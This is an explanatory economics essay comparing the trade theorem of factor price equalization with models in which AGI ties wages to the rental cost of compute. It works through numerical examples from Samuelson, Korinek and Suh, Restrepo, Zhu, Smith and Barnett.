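# Factor price equalization and the claim that wages converge to AI compute costs

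## How trade in goods can equalize wages between countries

Some economists who model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people are paid to do, conclude that workers would earn what it costs to have a computer do the same work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives that as computing resources (compute) expand, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce human work.

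Factor price equalization is a much older theorem about international trade that resembles the claim about AI. According to the theorem, under strict conditions, free trade in goods gives workers in different countries the same wage even if nobody migrates. In both arguments, a market other than the labor market determines wages. In the trade theorem it is the market for goods, and in the claim about AI it is the market for rented computers.

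A factor of production is an input such as labor, land or capital. Its price is what one unit earns, which is a wage for labor and a rental rate for land, machines or compute. In a competitive market, an input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit, because firms keep hiring as long as another worker would add more than the wage. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if they can replace each other at a fixed rate without limit. The AI models use this idea. In Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labor at the margin and the wage drops to capital's marginal product. In the trade theorem, which does not require perfect substitution, every industry uses labor and capital together, and the prices of the goods they produce determine the wage.

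### The Heckscher–Ohlin model

The theorem grew out of work by two Swedish economists, Eli Heckscher in 1919 and Bertil Ohlin in 1933. They wanted to explain comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than others, even if one is less productive at everything. They assumed that countries share the same technology and differ in how much of each factor they have, whereas earlier theory took national differences in the effectiveness of labor as given. America has a lot of land per worker, so it exports food, which takes a lot of land. Europe has many workers per acre, so it exports clothing, which takes a lot of labor. Trade then raises the demand for land in America and for labor in Europe, which narrows the gap in wages.

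Ohlin thought it would narrow only part of the way. Stolper and Samuelson (1941), in *Protection and Real Wages*, still called the tendency "necessarily incomplete", on the ground that equal factor prices would remove the differences in cost that give rise to trade, and with them trade itself. Samuelson (1948), in *International Trade and the Equalisation of Factor Prices*, set out to supply a proper proof of this and found that the proposition was false. Equal costs at the margin mean only that one more shipment would bring no gain. The existing shipments go on, and they are what keeps the costs equal. (Abba Lerner had solved the problem in 1933 as a student in London, in a mimeographed report that Samuelson saw only after publishing.)

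### Why two prices fix two wages

Take two goods and two factors. A unit of cloth needs 2 units of labor and 1 of capital; a unit of machinery needs 1 of labor and 2 of capital. Competition drives profit to zero, so each good sells for exactly what its inputs cost. If cloth sells for 40 and machinery for 35, then, writing w for the wage and r for the rental rate of capital,

2w + r = 40
w + 2r = 35

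and the only solution is w = 15, r = 10. Neither equation contains the number of workers in the country or its stock of capital. Any country that makes both goods with this technology and faces these prices pays 15.

Under factor price equalization, a country with more capital per worker does not pay higher wages. Suppose one country has 100 units of labor and 80 of capital, and another has 100 of labor and 140 of capital. To employ all its labor and capital, the first must make 40 units of cloth and 20 of machinery, and the second must make 20 of cloth and 60 of machinery. The second country uses its extra capital to make more machinery. Its workers use the same methods as workers in the first country and earn the same wage, though the country is richer because it owns more capital.

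The fixed recipes in this example are a simplification. Samuelson (1949), in *International Factor-Price Equalisation Once Again*, let firms vary the mix of labor and land, with constant returns to scale: doubling both inputs doubles output. Marginal products then depend only on the ratio of labor to land. Let x be labor per acre in food and y labor per acre in clothing, let f(x) and c(y) be the output of one acre, and let p be the price of food in units of clothing. Labor must earn the same in both industries, and so must land:

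p · f′(x) = c′(y)
p · [f(x) − x f′(x)] = c(y) − y c′(y)

Given p, these are two equations in the two unknowns x and y. Such a system can have more than one solution, but this one has only one because a higher wage relative to rent always raises the cost of clothing, the labor-intensive good, relative to food. A given price of food relative to clothing therefore implies one ratio of wages to rents, which determines the mix of inputs in each industry and thus the real wage. A firm hires until these conditions hold, regardless of the national totals. Samuelson compared firms to molecules in a gas at uniform temperature, which behave the same way whatever the size of the room.

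Samuelson's 1948 paper gives an example in which America has 100 units of land and 100 of labor, and Europe has 55 of land and 100 of labor. If people could move, 29 units of labor would go from Europe to America before both had the same ratio of land to labor. With trade alone, America puts 20 units of labor and 80 of land into food, Europe puts 8 of labor and 32 of land into food, and each puts the rest into clothing. On both continents, food then uses four units of land per unit of labor, and clothing uses a quarter of a unit. Wages are the same as they would be after the migration.

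### Who loses when prices change

The same equations show how wages change when trade changes prices. If the country with more capital opens up to imports and the price of cloth falls from 40 to 35, while machinery stays at 35, w and r both become 11.67. The 12.5% fall in the price of cloth cuts the wage by 22% and raises the rental rate by 17%.

The wage falls by more than the price of cloth because machinery makers employ labor too. Cheaper labor would let them profit at the old machinery price, so competition for capital bids up its rental rate until the profit is gone. The higher rental rate also raises the cost of making cloth, so the wage has to fall further to bring that cost down to 35. A unit of labor bought 0.43 units of machinery or 0.375 units of cloth before the change and buys 0.33 units of either afterward, so workers are worse off whichever good they buy.

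Under the Stolper–Samuelson theorem, a fall in the relative price of a good lowers the real return to the factor used intensively in its production and raises the real return to the other factor. Before 1941, most economists thought trade was very unlikely to reduce the real income of a group as large and mobile as labor. Stolper and Samuelson explained how it could. When a capital-rich country makes fewer watches and more wheat, the watch industry lets go more workers per unit of capital than wheat growers can take on at the old wage. The wage falls and both industries switch to methods that use more labor, so each worker has less capital to work with, even though the country's total stock of capital has not changed.

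National income still rises, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Although Samuelson favored freer trade, he concluded that in this model free trade harms American labor as much as open immigration would.

### What the theorem needs

The conditions are strict, and the example shows what each of them does.

*The same technology.* Suppose workers in one country are half as effective, so that cloth needs 4 units of labor there and machinery 2. The equations become 4w + r = 40 and 2w + 2r = 35, and the wage is 7.5 with the rental rate still at 10. A unit of *effective* labor still earns 15, so equalization holds in a weaker form, but each worker there earns half as much. Samuelson had grave doubts about this condition from the start. He observed that similar workers with similar equipment produce substantially different amounts even in different cities of the United States,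 and that practical know-how does not come from reading a book.

Factor price equalization assumes that there are no trade costs. If shipping a unit of cloth costs 5, cloth might sell for 35 in the exporting country and 40 in the importing country, while machinery sells for 35 in both. The wage would then be 11.67 in the exporting country and 15 in the importing country. A price difference of about 14% in cloth produces a wage difference of about 29%, through the same magnification that makes workers vulnerable to price changes.

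*Both goods made in both countries.* With the recipes above, a country can employ all its labor and capital only if its ratio of capital to labor lies between 1/2, the ratio in cloth, and 2, the ratio in machinery. If a country with 100 units of labor and 40 of capital puts all its capital into cloth, it can employ only 80 units of labor. Competition from the other 20 drives the wage down to zero because the recipes are fixed. If firms could adopt more labor-intensive methods, the wage would fall less, but it would still end up below 15.

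Samuelson explained the limits with a parable. In a single world economy without borders, an angel declares some of the workers and acres in each industry American and the rest European. Production and pay do not change. The angel can create countries with quite different ratios of labor to land, but each country's ratio must lie between those of the two industries. The closer the industries' ratios are, the narrower this range. In a variant of the America–Europe case, clothing uses 100 units of labor with 77 of land, and food uses 100 with 78. Both continents then lie outside the range, and trade cannot equalize wages without some migration.

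*No reversal of factor intensities.* In a modified example, cloth needs 1 unit of each input and sells for 25. Machinery sells for 35, and firms can make it with either 1 unit of labor and 2 of capital or 2 of labor and 1 of capital. The zero-profit conditions hold at a wage of 15 and a rental rate of 10, where firms choose the first method, and also at a wage of 10 and a rental rate of 15, where they choose the second. A country with 1.5 units of capital per unit of labor has the wage of 15, and a country with 0.75 has the wage of 10. The wage is 50 percent higher in the first country, even though both countries have the same technology, face the same prices and make both goods. Goods prices no longer determine a single wage because machinery is the capital-intensive good in the first country and the labor-intensive good in the second.

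The number of goods also matters. With two goods and three factors, there are two equations for three unknown factor prices, and a country with more of the third factor can pay more for the other two. Extra goods don't prevent equalization, and goods with very unusual input needs make it more likely by widening the range of countries that can take part. In *Equality of Factor Prices in World Trade*, McKenzie (1955) used activity analysis, which treats production as a choice among fixed recipes, to work out more general conditions under which world prices of goods imply equal factor prices. Equalization also requires constant returns to scale. Samuelson noted that where large-scale production is cheaper, wages can differ greatly between large and small free-trade areas with the same proportions of factors.

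### The evidence

Wages differ enormously between countries, so the theorem's conclusion is false in its plain form, and economists study which of its conditions fail. The most obvious candidate is the assumption of equal productivity, and *International Factor Price Differences* (Trefler, 1993) is its best-known test. Trefler let the productivity of each factor vary by country, as with the half-effective workers above, and found that this change alone accounted for much of the international variation in factor prices and much of the labor and capital embodied in trade.

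If a country's workers are half as effective as those elsewhere, every industry in that country should need twice the labor to produce the same output. Fisher and Marshall (2010), in *Leontief Was Not Right After All*, tested this directly with data on each industry's inputs and strongly rejected it. Differences in technology are too complex to describe with a single productivity number for each factor in each country.

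Factor price equalization may still be a useful approximation. Morrow and Trefler (2015), in *HOV Redux*, used data for 40 countries and found that a model with equal wages per unit of effective labor could match about 90% of the variation in wages, in the use of inputs and in the factor content of trade. The fit was worst for the pay of ordinary labor relative to educated labor. Morrow and Trefler (2017), in *Endowments, Skill-Biased Technology, and Factor Prices*, gave that failure much more weight, using a richer model and data on the wages of skilled and unskilled workers in 38 countries. Without the wage data, they could not tell whether an industry in China, for instance, employed many unskilled workers because their wages were low or because each produced little.

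Under the theorem, a country's supply of skilled workers should not affect their pay as long as the country stays within the range where equalization holds. More skilled workers should instead raise the output of skill-intensive industries, just as the capital-rich country in the example made more machinery. But Morrow and Trefler found that, after adjustment for productivity, relative supplies accounted for 96% of the international variation in the pay of skilled relative to unskilled workers, and the mix of industries offset hardly any of it. Morrow and Trefler (2022), in *How do endowments determine trade*, similarly found that, among 39 countries, those with many skilled workers absorb them mainly by using more of them within each industry. Relative wages and technology explained similar shares of these differences in skill use.

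So productivity differences explain much, but not all, of the wage differences between countries. In the 2017 estimates, richer countries get more out of both skilled and unskilled workers, and their advantage is larger in skilled work. The estimates cannot distinguish better technology from better-trained workers, because both enter the equations in the same way.

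## How a machine substitute ties the wage to the return on capital

In the AI claim, a worker and a machine in the same place earn the same because each can do the other's work, and no employer will pay more for one than for the other. The trade theorem instead describes how the prices of goods equalize the price of one factor in two places. The AI argument doesn't depend on trade and works in an economy with a single good.

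Trade equalizes wages only if both countries make both goods. Similarly, machines pull the wage down to their rental price only if people and machines still do some of the same tasks. As long as these overlaps remain, adding a machine doesn't change the wage in either the trade theorem or the AI model.

Korinek and Suh build on research about automation and do not name the trade theorem. When they write that "factor returns are equalized", they mean capital and labor within one economy. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence used the phrase "factor-price equalization" in *New World Order* (2014) for the pull of Chinese and Indian wages on American ones, and treated machines replacing workers as a separate and larger development. Their usage is looser than the theorem, since they describe capital moving to wherever it earns most, and in the theorem no factor moves.

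### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh treat all work as a collection of tasks, ranked by how much computation each one takes. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain threshold and none above it, and the threshold rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one task can replace another and is below 1 for complements. Korinek and Suh mostly use 0.5.

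They define one unit of capital as the amount that does one worker's work on any task below the threshold. When the wage equals the return on capital, a worker therefore earns the rental price of the machine that could replace them, not an interest rate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) drops this simplification and lets productivity vary from task to task. Each task goes to whichever factor does it more cheaply. On a task where the two cost the same, a worker who is twice as productive as a unit of capital earns twice that unit's rental price.

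Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of capital, L the number of workers and A a productivity parameter. With an elasticity of 0.5, and as long as labor is scarce, output and the wage are

Y = A / [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L]
w = Y²(1 − m)² / (A L²)

Labor is scarce as long as K/m, the machine work per automated task, exceeds L/(1 − m), the human work per remaining task. People then work only on tasks that machines cannot do, and the wage is above the return on capital. Once m reaches K/(K + L), every task gets the same amount of work. If machines can do a larger share of tasks than that, firms put some people on tasks that machines could also do. Output is then A(K + L), and a worker and a unit of capital each earn A.

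Take A = 1, one worker and four units of capital.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Automation raises the wage at first, because it puts idle capital to use and lets the worker concentrate on half the tasks, which are now the bottleneck. The wage peaks at about 2.62, when machines can do 55% of tasks. After that, the worker has so few tasks left that more work on them adds little. Output keeps rising, but capital's income rises by more than output does, so the wage falls.

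At 80% the wage is back to 1, its level with no automation. The economy has the equivalent of five workers where it had one and produces five times as much, and each of the five earns what the one worker did.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) accepts that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but argues that this should not reassure us about wages. A common reply to worries about AI and wages is that this advantage means people will always gain from trading with machines. Comparative advantage does imply that both parties gain from trade, but it does not determine how they divide the gain, and the division can turn against people. Korinek points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over humans, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. In the numerical example, the worker never earns less than 1,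 the wage in a world without machines, but the wage can still fall from 2.62.

The wage can fall abruptly. The threshold K/(K + L) does not depend on the elasticity, but the height of the wage peak does. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage rises until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then falls by about 85% by the time they can do 91%. Someone extrapolating from the wage data at 80% would therefore expect wages to keep rising.

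### Which side of the peak

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, study a similar hump in the wage. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so more automation would raise the average wage in each. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

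I would not lean hard on the estimate.

The calculated effect of a lower labor share depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. For the United States, this logarithm is positive if capital is counted in dollars and negative if it is counted in thousands of dollars, so the choice of unit can change the sign of the result. Korinek and Suh avoid the problem by counting capital in worker-equivalents, which are clear in theory but hard to measure.

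The level of the wage floor is also an assumption. The economist Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that perfect substitution fixes the wage at some constant but that theory alone does not determine which one. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital only performs workers' tasks, so a worker at the floor is no more productive than one without equipment. Trammell describes an economy in which capital also serves as equipment that people and robots both use. If equipment earns half of output, the wage rises with capital per worker until capital per worker equals the capital embodied in one robot, and then stops rising. The wage stops at a higher level when a robot embodies more capital. It stops at 1 if a robot embodies 4 units of capital and at 5 if it embodies 100.

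### Four simulated futures

So far the capital stock has been fixed. In the full model, households save, and they save more when automation raises the return on capital. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which eventually lowers the wage, and new capital, which raises it. They simulated four versions of the model, which differ in how hard the hardest human tasks are and how quickly machines become able to do them.

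| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Output grows about 2% a year; wages rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse around year 3; growth takes off sooner |
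| Bout of automation | Machines take over a large share of tasks quickly, but an endless tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In all four scenarios, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and A is 0.5. The starting wage is therefore about 1.4 and the floor is 0.5, so a fall to the floor cuts the wage by almost two-thirds. The wage collapses before full automation because labor stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches K/(K + L), which is always less than 100%. In the bout scenario, the economy crosses that threshold and later crosses back, once it has built enough capital to make labor scarce again.

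Wages can rise forever if the tail of hard tasks is thick enough and households save enough. The tail determines how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks, and saving determines how fast capital can grow. In the long run, capital's growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is depreciation and η is households' reluctance to let consumption vary over time. In the simulations, this rate is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, or 18% a year.

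If the human share of tasks shrinks by up to 9% a year, wages grow at twice that rate, so faster automation benefits workers by raising wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, capital accumulates too slowly to keep pace with automation. Wages still grow, at twice the difference between 18% and the rate of shrinkage, but output grows faster than wages and the labor share falls toward zero. (The proposition as printed gives a labor share approaching one in this range, which is inconsistent with its own growth rates.) Above 18%, the wage falls to the floor and stays there.

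Saving helps wages in this model because the pace of automation doesn't depend on the amount of capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, stresses that the standard link from more capital to higher wages depends critically on that kind of assumption. If abundant capital led firms to develop more labor-replacing machines, saving would speed up the automation whose effect on wages it is supposed to offset.

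As Korinek and colleagues recount, Caselli and Manning showed in 2019 that new technology cannot lower the average wage if capital is available without limit at a fixed return. This well-known result seems to contradict the wage collapse, but the two are consistent because the return is not fixed in the AGI scenarios. It rises from about 0.16 to 0.5, and no amount of saving brings it back down, because every new machine is as useful as the last. If people still had some tasks to do, extra capital would run into a shortage of labor and its return would fall.

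Over the next few years, how quickly capital grows matters more than the long-run limit. In the 2026 model from the research institute of Anthropic, an AI developer, each 1% rise in the rental rate of capital lowers the wage by about two-thirds of a percent. In the model's middle scenario for 2030, the wage would be 5.5% higher than without AI if capital were unlimited, but it is only 1.9% higher when capital responds more slowly (before counting the frictions of changing jobs).

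In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI and the average wage is 9.7% higher, while the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations but 33.6% higher in all others. Machines remain cheaper than people on the tasks they have taken over, so even in this scenario the wage has not fallen to the cost of renting a machine. Wages also split in Korinek and Suh's model when workers differ in skill. Workers who can only do tasks below the automation threshold earn the wage floor. Those who can do harder tasks earn more, but their number shrinks as the threshold rises.

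### What changes the result

If production also needs a fixed factor, something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, then adding machines makes each machine less productive. Households stop adding capital when its return has fallen to ρ + δ. With the simulation's values that is 0.14, well below the earlier floor of 0.5, and the wage also falls to that level if the automated share of tasks tends to 100%. A thick tail no longer prevents this. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed factor 10% of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years and labor stopped being scarce after 25. How much land and energy would constrain an AI economy is in dispute.

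Automated research works in the opposite direction. The wage floor is A, so technical progress raises it, and if machines also do research, A can grow faster and faster. Korinek and Suh show that output and wages explode in finite time if research and production are automated enough relative to how much harder new ideas become to find. Their proof assumes an elasticity of 1, which makes a shortage of human work less of a bottleneck than in the main model, and they expect fixed factors to limit this growth eventually. Over the short horizon of the 2026 model, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% higher by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

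Society may reserve some tasks for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek adds therapists and childcare workers, whose clients may want a real human connection, and athletes, whose fans want to watch a fellow human. He expects many such niches to erode as machines improve and people get used to them.

If they did last, they would have a large effect on wages. With the simulation's parameters, permanently reserving a tenth of all tasks for humans would raise the wage from 1.4 to about 13.7. That figure depends on complementarity, meaning that buyers keep wanting the human services even as these become very expensive. A government could also slow automation deliberately. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would start doing so around year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially, but the economy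 would eventually forgo almost all of its potential output.

*Compute as specific capital.* Korinek and Suh's main model lets firms move capital freely between tasks, as if a truck could become a server. They also consider a sudden advance that makes a block of tasks automatable, but only with compute that nobody has built yet. The earlier example economy has one worker and four units of ordinary capital, which can do half the tasks. If AI now makes another 30% of tasks automatable, only people can do the remaining 20%.

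| Units of compute | Wage | Return on compute | Return on other capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first unit) | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| 2.4 | 2.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At first, people still do most of the newly automatable work. A unit of compute earns the same as a worker, and each added unit lowers both the wage and the return on compute. At 1.5 units, compute does all of this work, and the worker does only the tasks that require a person. Beyond that point, more compute complements the worker instead of competing, so the wage rises while the return on compute falls. At 2.4 units, the return on compute equals the return on other capital. After that, investors add both kinds of capital together and the wage keeps rising.

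If some tasks still require people, the wage therefore equals the rental price of compute only temporarily, while compute is too scarce to do all the work it is capable of. During that time, a high price of compute goes with a high wage. If machines can do every task, workers have no other tasks to move to, and the wage stays equal to the rental price of compute.

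## What the cost of compute implies for the level of wages

If machines can do every task, a worker earns the rental price of an equivalent machine, but this doesn't determine how much the machine costs. Restrepo makes that cost depend on the task and writes α for the amount of compute needed to do one person's work on it.

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of drafting and one unit of nursing. A computer, with a robot attached where necessary, needs 1 unit of compute to match a person at drafting and 4 to match a person at nursing, so a unit of output takes 5 units of compute. The economy has 100 units of compute and 10 workers. A worker frees 1 unit of compute by drafting or 4 by nursing, so all ten nurse. Together they free 40 units, and the economy produces as much as 140 units of compute would without workers, which is 28 units of output. Each nurse frees enough compute to make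 0.8 units of output, which is the wage.

Restrepo's general formula is

wage = A × CEU

where A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is also compute's real price. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the α of the most compute-intensive task the worker can do. The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce: a hospital that replaced a nurse would have to take 4 units of compute away from some other use.

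More compute leaves the wage unchanged in this economy but shrinks the labor share. With 100 units of compute, workers receive 8 of the 28 units of output, or 29%. With 1,000 units, they still receive 8, but of 208, or 4%. Restrepo expects the share to fall to almost nothing because computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, while he puts a human brain at 10^18 at most. But he puts current capacity at only 10^21, and a few billion brains come to at least 10^24. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, compute would have to grow several thousandfold to match the human total.

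### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. He suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, and its price bounded, while the economy grows. His candidates for this category include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists.

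As compute accumulates, firms automate every bottleneck. If some bottleneck work were still done only by people, its value would rise until automating it became profitable. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, but the same ceiling applies to their wages. If musicians cost more than the compute that could replace them, for example, someone would use the compute instead. Musicians who keep their jobs therefore earn less than that compute would cost, A × CEU, and their work isn't automated because their pay is so low.

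### Above the old wage, below the peak

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh. The drafting and nursing economy shows how both can be true.

| Stage | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| No computers | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 units of compute, able to draft only | 10 | 1 |
| 100 units of compute, able to draft and nurse | 28 | 0.8 |

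Restrepo compares the last row with the first because his "before" is an economy with no compute. The collapse is the fall from the middle row to the last. People in the middle row earn a premium because only they can nurse, and they lose it when computers learn to nurse. Restrepo's own model has this drop when compute is already plentiful and know-how is the constraint. If the know-how comes first and compute accumulates slowly, the wage in this example rises from 0.5 to 0.8 without reaching 1. Restrepo proves that total wages rise steadily along such a path, though some groups' wages fall for a time.

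To prove that wages end up above the old level, he imagines a few workers leaving to live as people did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, they would produce exactly what they used to earn. In competitive markets, no such move can raise total output, so the wage they give up must be at least as high as the old one.

The argument depends on people and compute being the only scarce inputs. People who actually left the AI economy would want farmland, buildings and tools, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, and replies that the combined income from labor, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, leaving a worker who owns no land worse off.

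### Putting a dollar figure on the ceiling

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, states the limit in terms that one can look up or at least guess:

wage ≤ λ · k · r

For a task that agents can also do, the hourly wage can be at most λkr, the cost of the compute agents need to match an hour of human work. The rental rate r is the price of a chip-hour, the compute intensity k is the number of chip-hours an agent uses per hour of work, and the productivity ratio λ is the number of agent hours that match one human hour, so λ is above 1 if the person is more productive. At a wage above λkr, firms would give the task entirely to agents. If people and agents both do the task, the wage equals λkr.

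For a frontier model, Zhu takes k to be one hour on an H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, and r, the rent, to be $2 an hour. If a person and an agent are equally productive, the wage ceiling is $2 an hour. For tasks a small model can handle, k is 0.05 and the ceiling is 10 cents an hour. Zhu offers these figures as illustrations at 2024–25 prices and gives no source for k, which affects the ceiling as much as r does.

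The ceiling limits what a task pays, not what a person can earn. In the example economy, drafting pays at most 0.2, but anyone who can work as a nurse can earn more by doing that instead. A wage of ten cents an hour for summarizing documents threatens people who cannot move to a task that takes more compute.

Chip rents have risen since Zhu's figures. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange such rentals. By mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction rate of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. These figures come from different indexes and don't form a single series, but the mid-October rates would put Zhu's $2 ceiling at roughly $2.70 to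 $3.50 if k had stayed the same.

The cost of having AI do a given task has almost certainly fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, math and software benchmarks falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A newer estimate, published in September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is a fall of about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, work that cost $2 an hour would cost about 15 cents an hour after a year. When chip rents are rising, a fall like this must come from using less compute per task or from thinner profit margins.

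The cost of running the best models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. The wage ceiling may therefore be rising for workers whose jobs only the newest models can do, while it is falling fast for workers whose jobs an older model can do.

Cheaper AI does not by itself mean lower real wages, however. If the compute requirement for both tasks in the example halves, to 0.5 for drafting and 2 for nursing, a unit of output takes 2.5 units of compute instead of 5, so each unit of compute is worth twice as much output. The nurse saves half as much compute as before, but each unit is worth twice as much, so the nurse still earns 0.8. Zhu concludes that the ceiling approaches zero as k falls, but that calculation holds r constant and covers only one task at a time. If AI became cheaper at everything, goods would become cheaper too. Workers lose when AI improves faster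 at their work than at making what they buy. A paralegal whose rent and groceries still depend on land and other people's labor is in that position now.

### Scarcity and market power

The price of compute also depends on its supply. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. An agent that runs continuously works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee. Even so, the estimate for frontier agents is small compared with a world workforce of several billion, so their price could stay well above the cost of electricity and chips for some time. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of frontier access while everyday users move to smaller models.

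A shortage raises rents even when many suppliers compete, but market power can also make prices high. Suppose an AI agent costs $2 an hour to run and the person it could replace earns $30. Competition among many AI suppliers pulls the price toward $2. A monopolist could charge $29, take over much of the work and leave the remaining workers' wages almost unchanged. It would then collect most of the gain from automation. Zhu notes that breaking up such a monopoly would lower the wage ceiling and that a tax on compute would raise it.

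Evidence on suppliers' market power is mixed. SemiAnalysis reports that chip-rental firms went from undercutting each other to dictating prices, prepayments and contract lengths when nearly everything was sold out. For model use, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% in a single month, while chip rents rose. It attributes the drop to sharper competition among model suppliers, but the average is weighted by volume, so customers switching to cheaper models would also lower it.

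### The comparative advantage objection

The best-known optimistic argument also rests on scarce compute. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argued that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time he could spend on deals. When he reposted the piece in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain, and that it depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people.

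Smith gives the example of a doctor's appointment. In an hour, a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for the appointment would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human sees the patient. Smith thinks more compute wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it.

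The example also shows that the cost of compute can cap a wage without determining it. The human doctor does a fifth of what the AI doctor does, so she replaces a fifth of its compute. That fifth is worth $400 in engineering, which is the ceiling on her wage, but she earns only $200. As AI produces more engineering while the number of human doctors stays fixed, medical care becomes scarcer relative to engineering and her pay rises. Once an AI appointment is worth as much as the engineering it displaces, compute is used in medicine too, and she then earns a fifth of what the AI doctor's compute earns.

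Restrepo replies that the theory of comparative advantage does not require both trading partners to specialize completely. If one partner is big enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. Here the big partner is the stock of computers, and humans have to accept its prices.

Smith could answer that the value of compute keeps rising, as it does in the version of Restrepo's model where AI also does scientific research. If compute grows at rate g in that version, wages grow at g/β and output at g + g/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, wages would grow 10% a year and output 30%, so workers would get much richer while their share of income fell toward zero.

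Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, extends Korinek's point about comparative advantage by arguing that, with no floor under wages, the pay at which people find work might be too low to buy food. People could still refuse to trade and support themselves, as in Restrepo's proof, but only if they kept the land they needed to do so.

Smith largely concedes this. AI and people both use energy and land, and he says motor vehicles replaced horses because the city land and human care that horses needed had more profitable uses. He expects the cost of chip factories to keep compute scarce, a limit that doesn't affect human consumption, and he favors laws that would stop data centers from taking too much energy and land.

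### Land, energy and returns to scale

Barnett's case can be written with a standard production function:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · T^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is the number of human and AI workers combined, K is other capital, T is land or any other input that investment cannot expand, and A is now the general level of technology. If L and K both grow by a factor of N while T stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of N^(−c), where c is T's share of income. If that share is 5%, a thousandfold expansion of L and K cuts the wage by 29%, and A must rise by 41% to offset the cut. If the share is 30%, the same expansion cuts the wage by 87%, and A must rise eightfold.

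Natural resources earn a small share of income today, which favors the milder case for now. But the formula holds that share constant. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share will rise as they become scarce, and wages will fall faster.

Barnett thinks technological progress may well keep wages up for many years, even as AI workers multiply. He doubts that it can do so forever, since productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129. Once progress stalls, adding AI workers pushes the wage down toward the cost of running one, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. He thinks wages could also fall much sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they need. He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they do so within 100. These guesses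 are only about wages, and he expects that people could live well on investments or government transfers.

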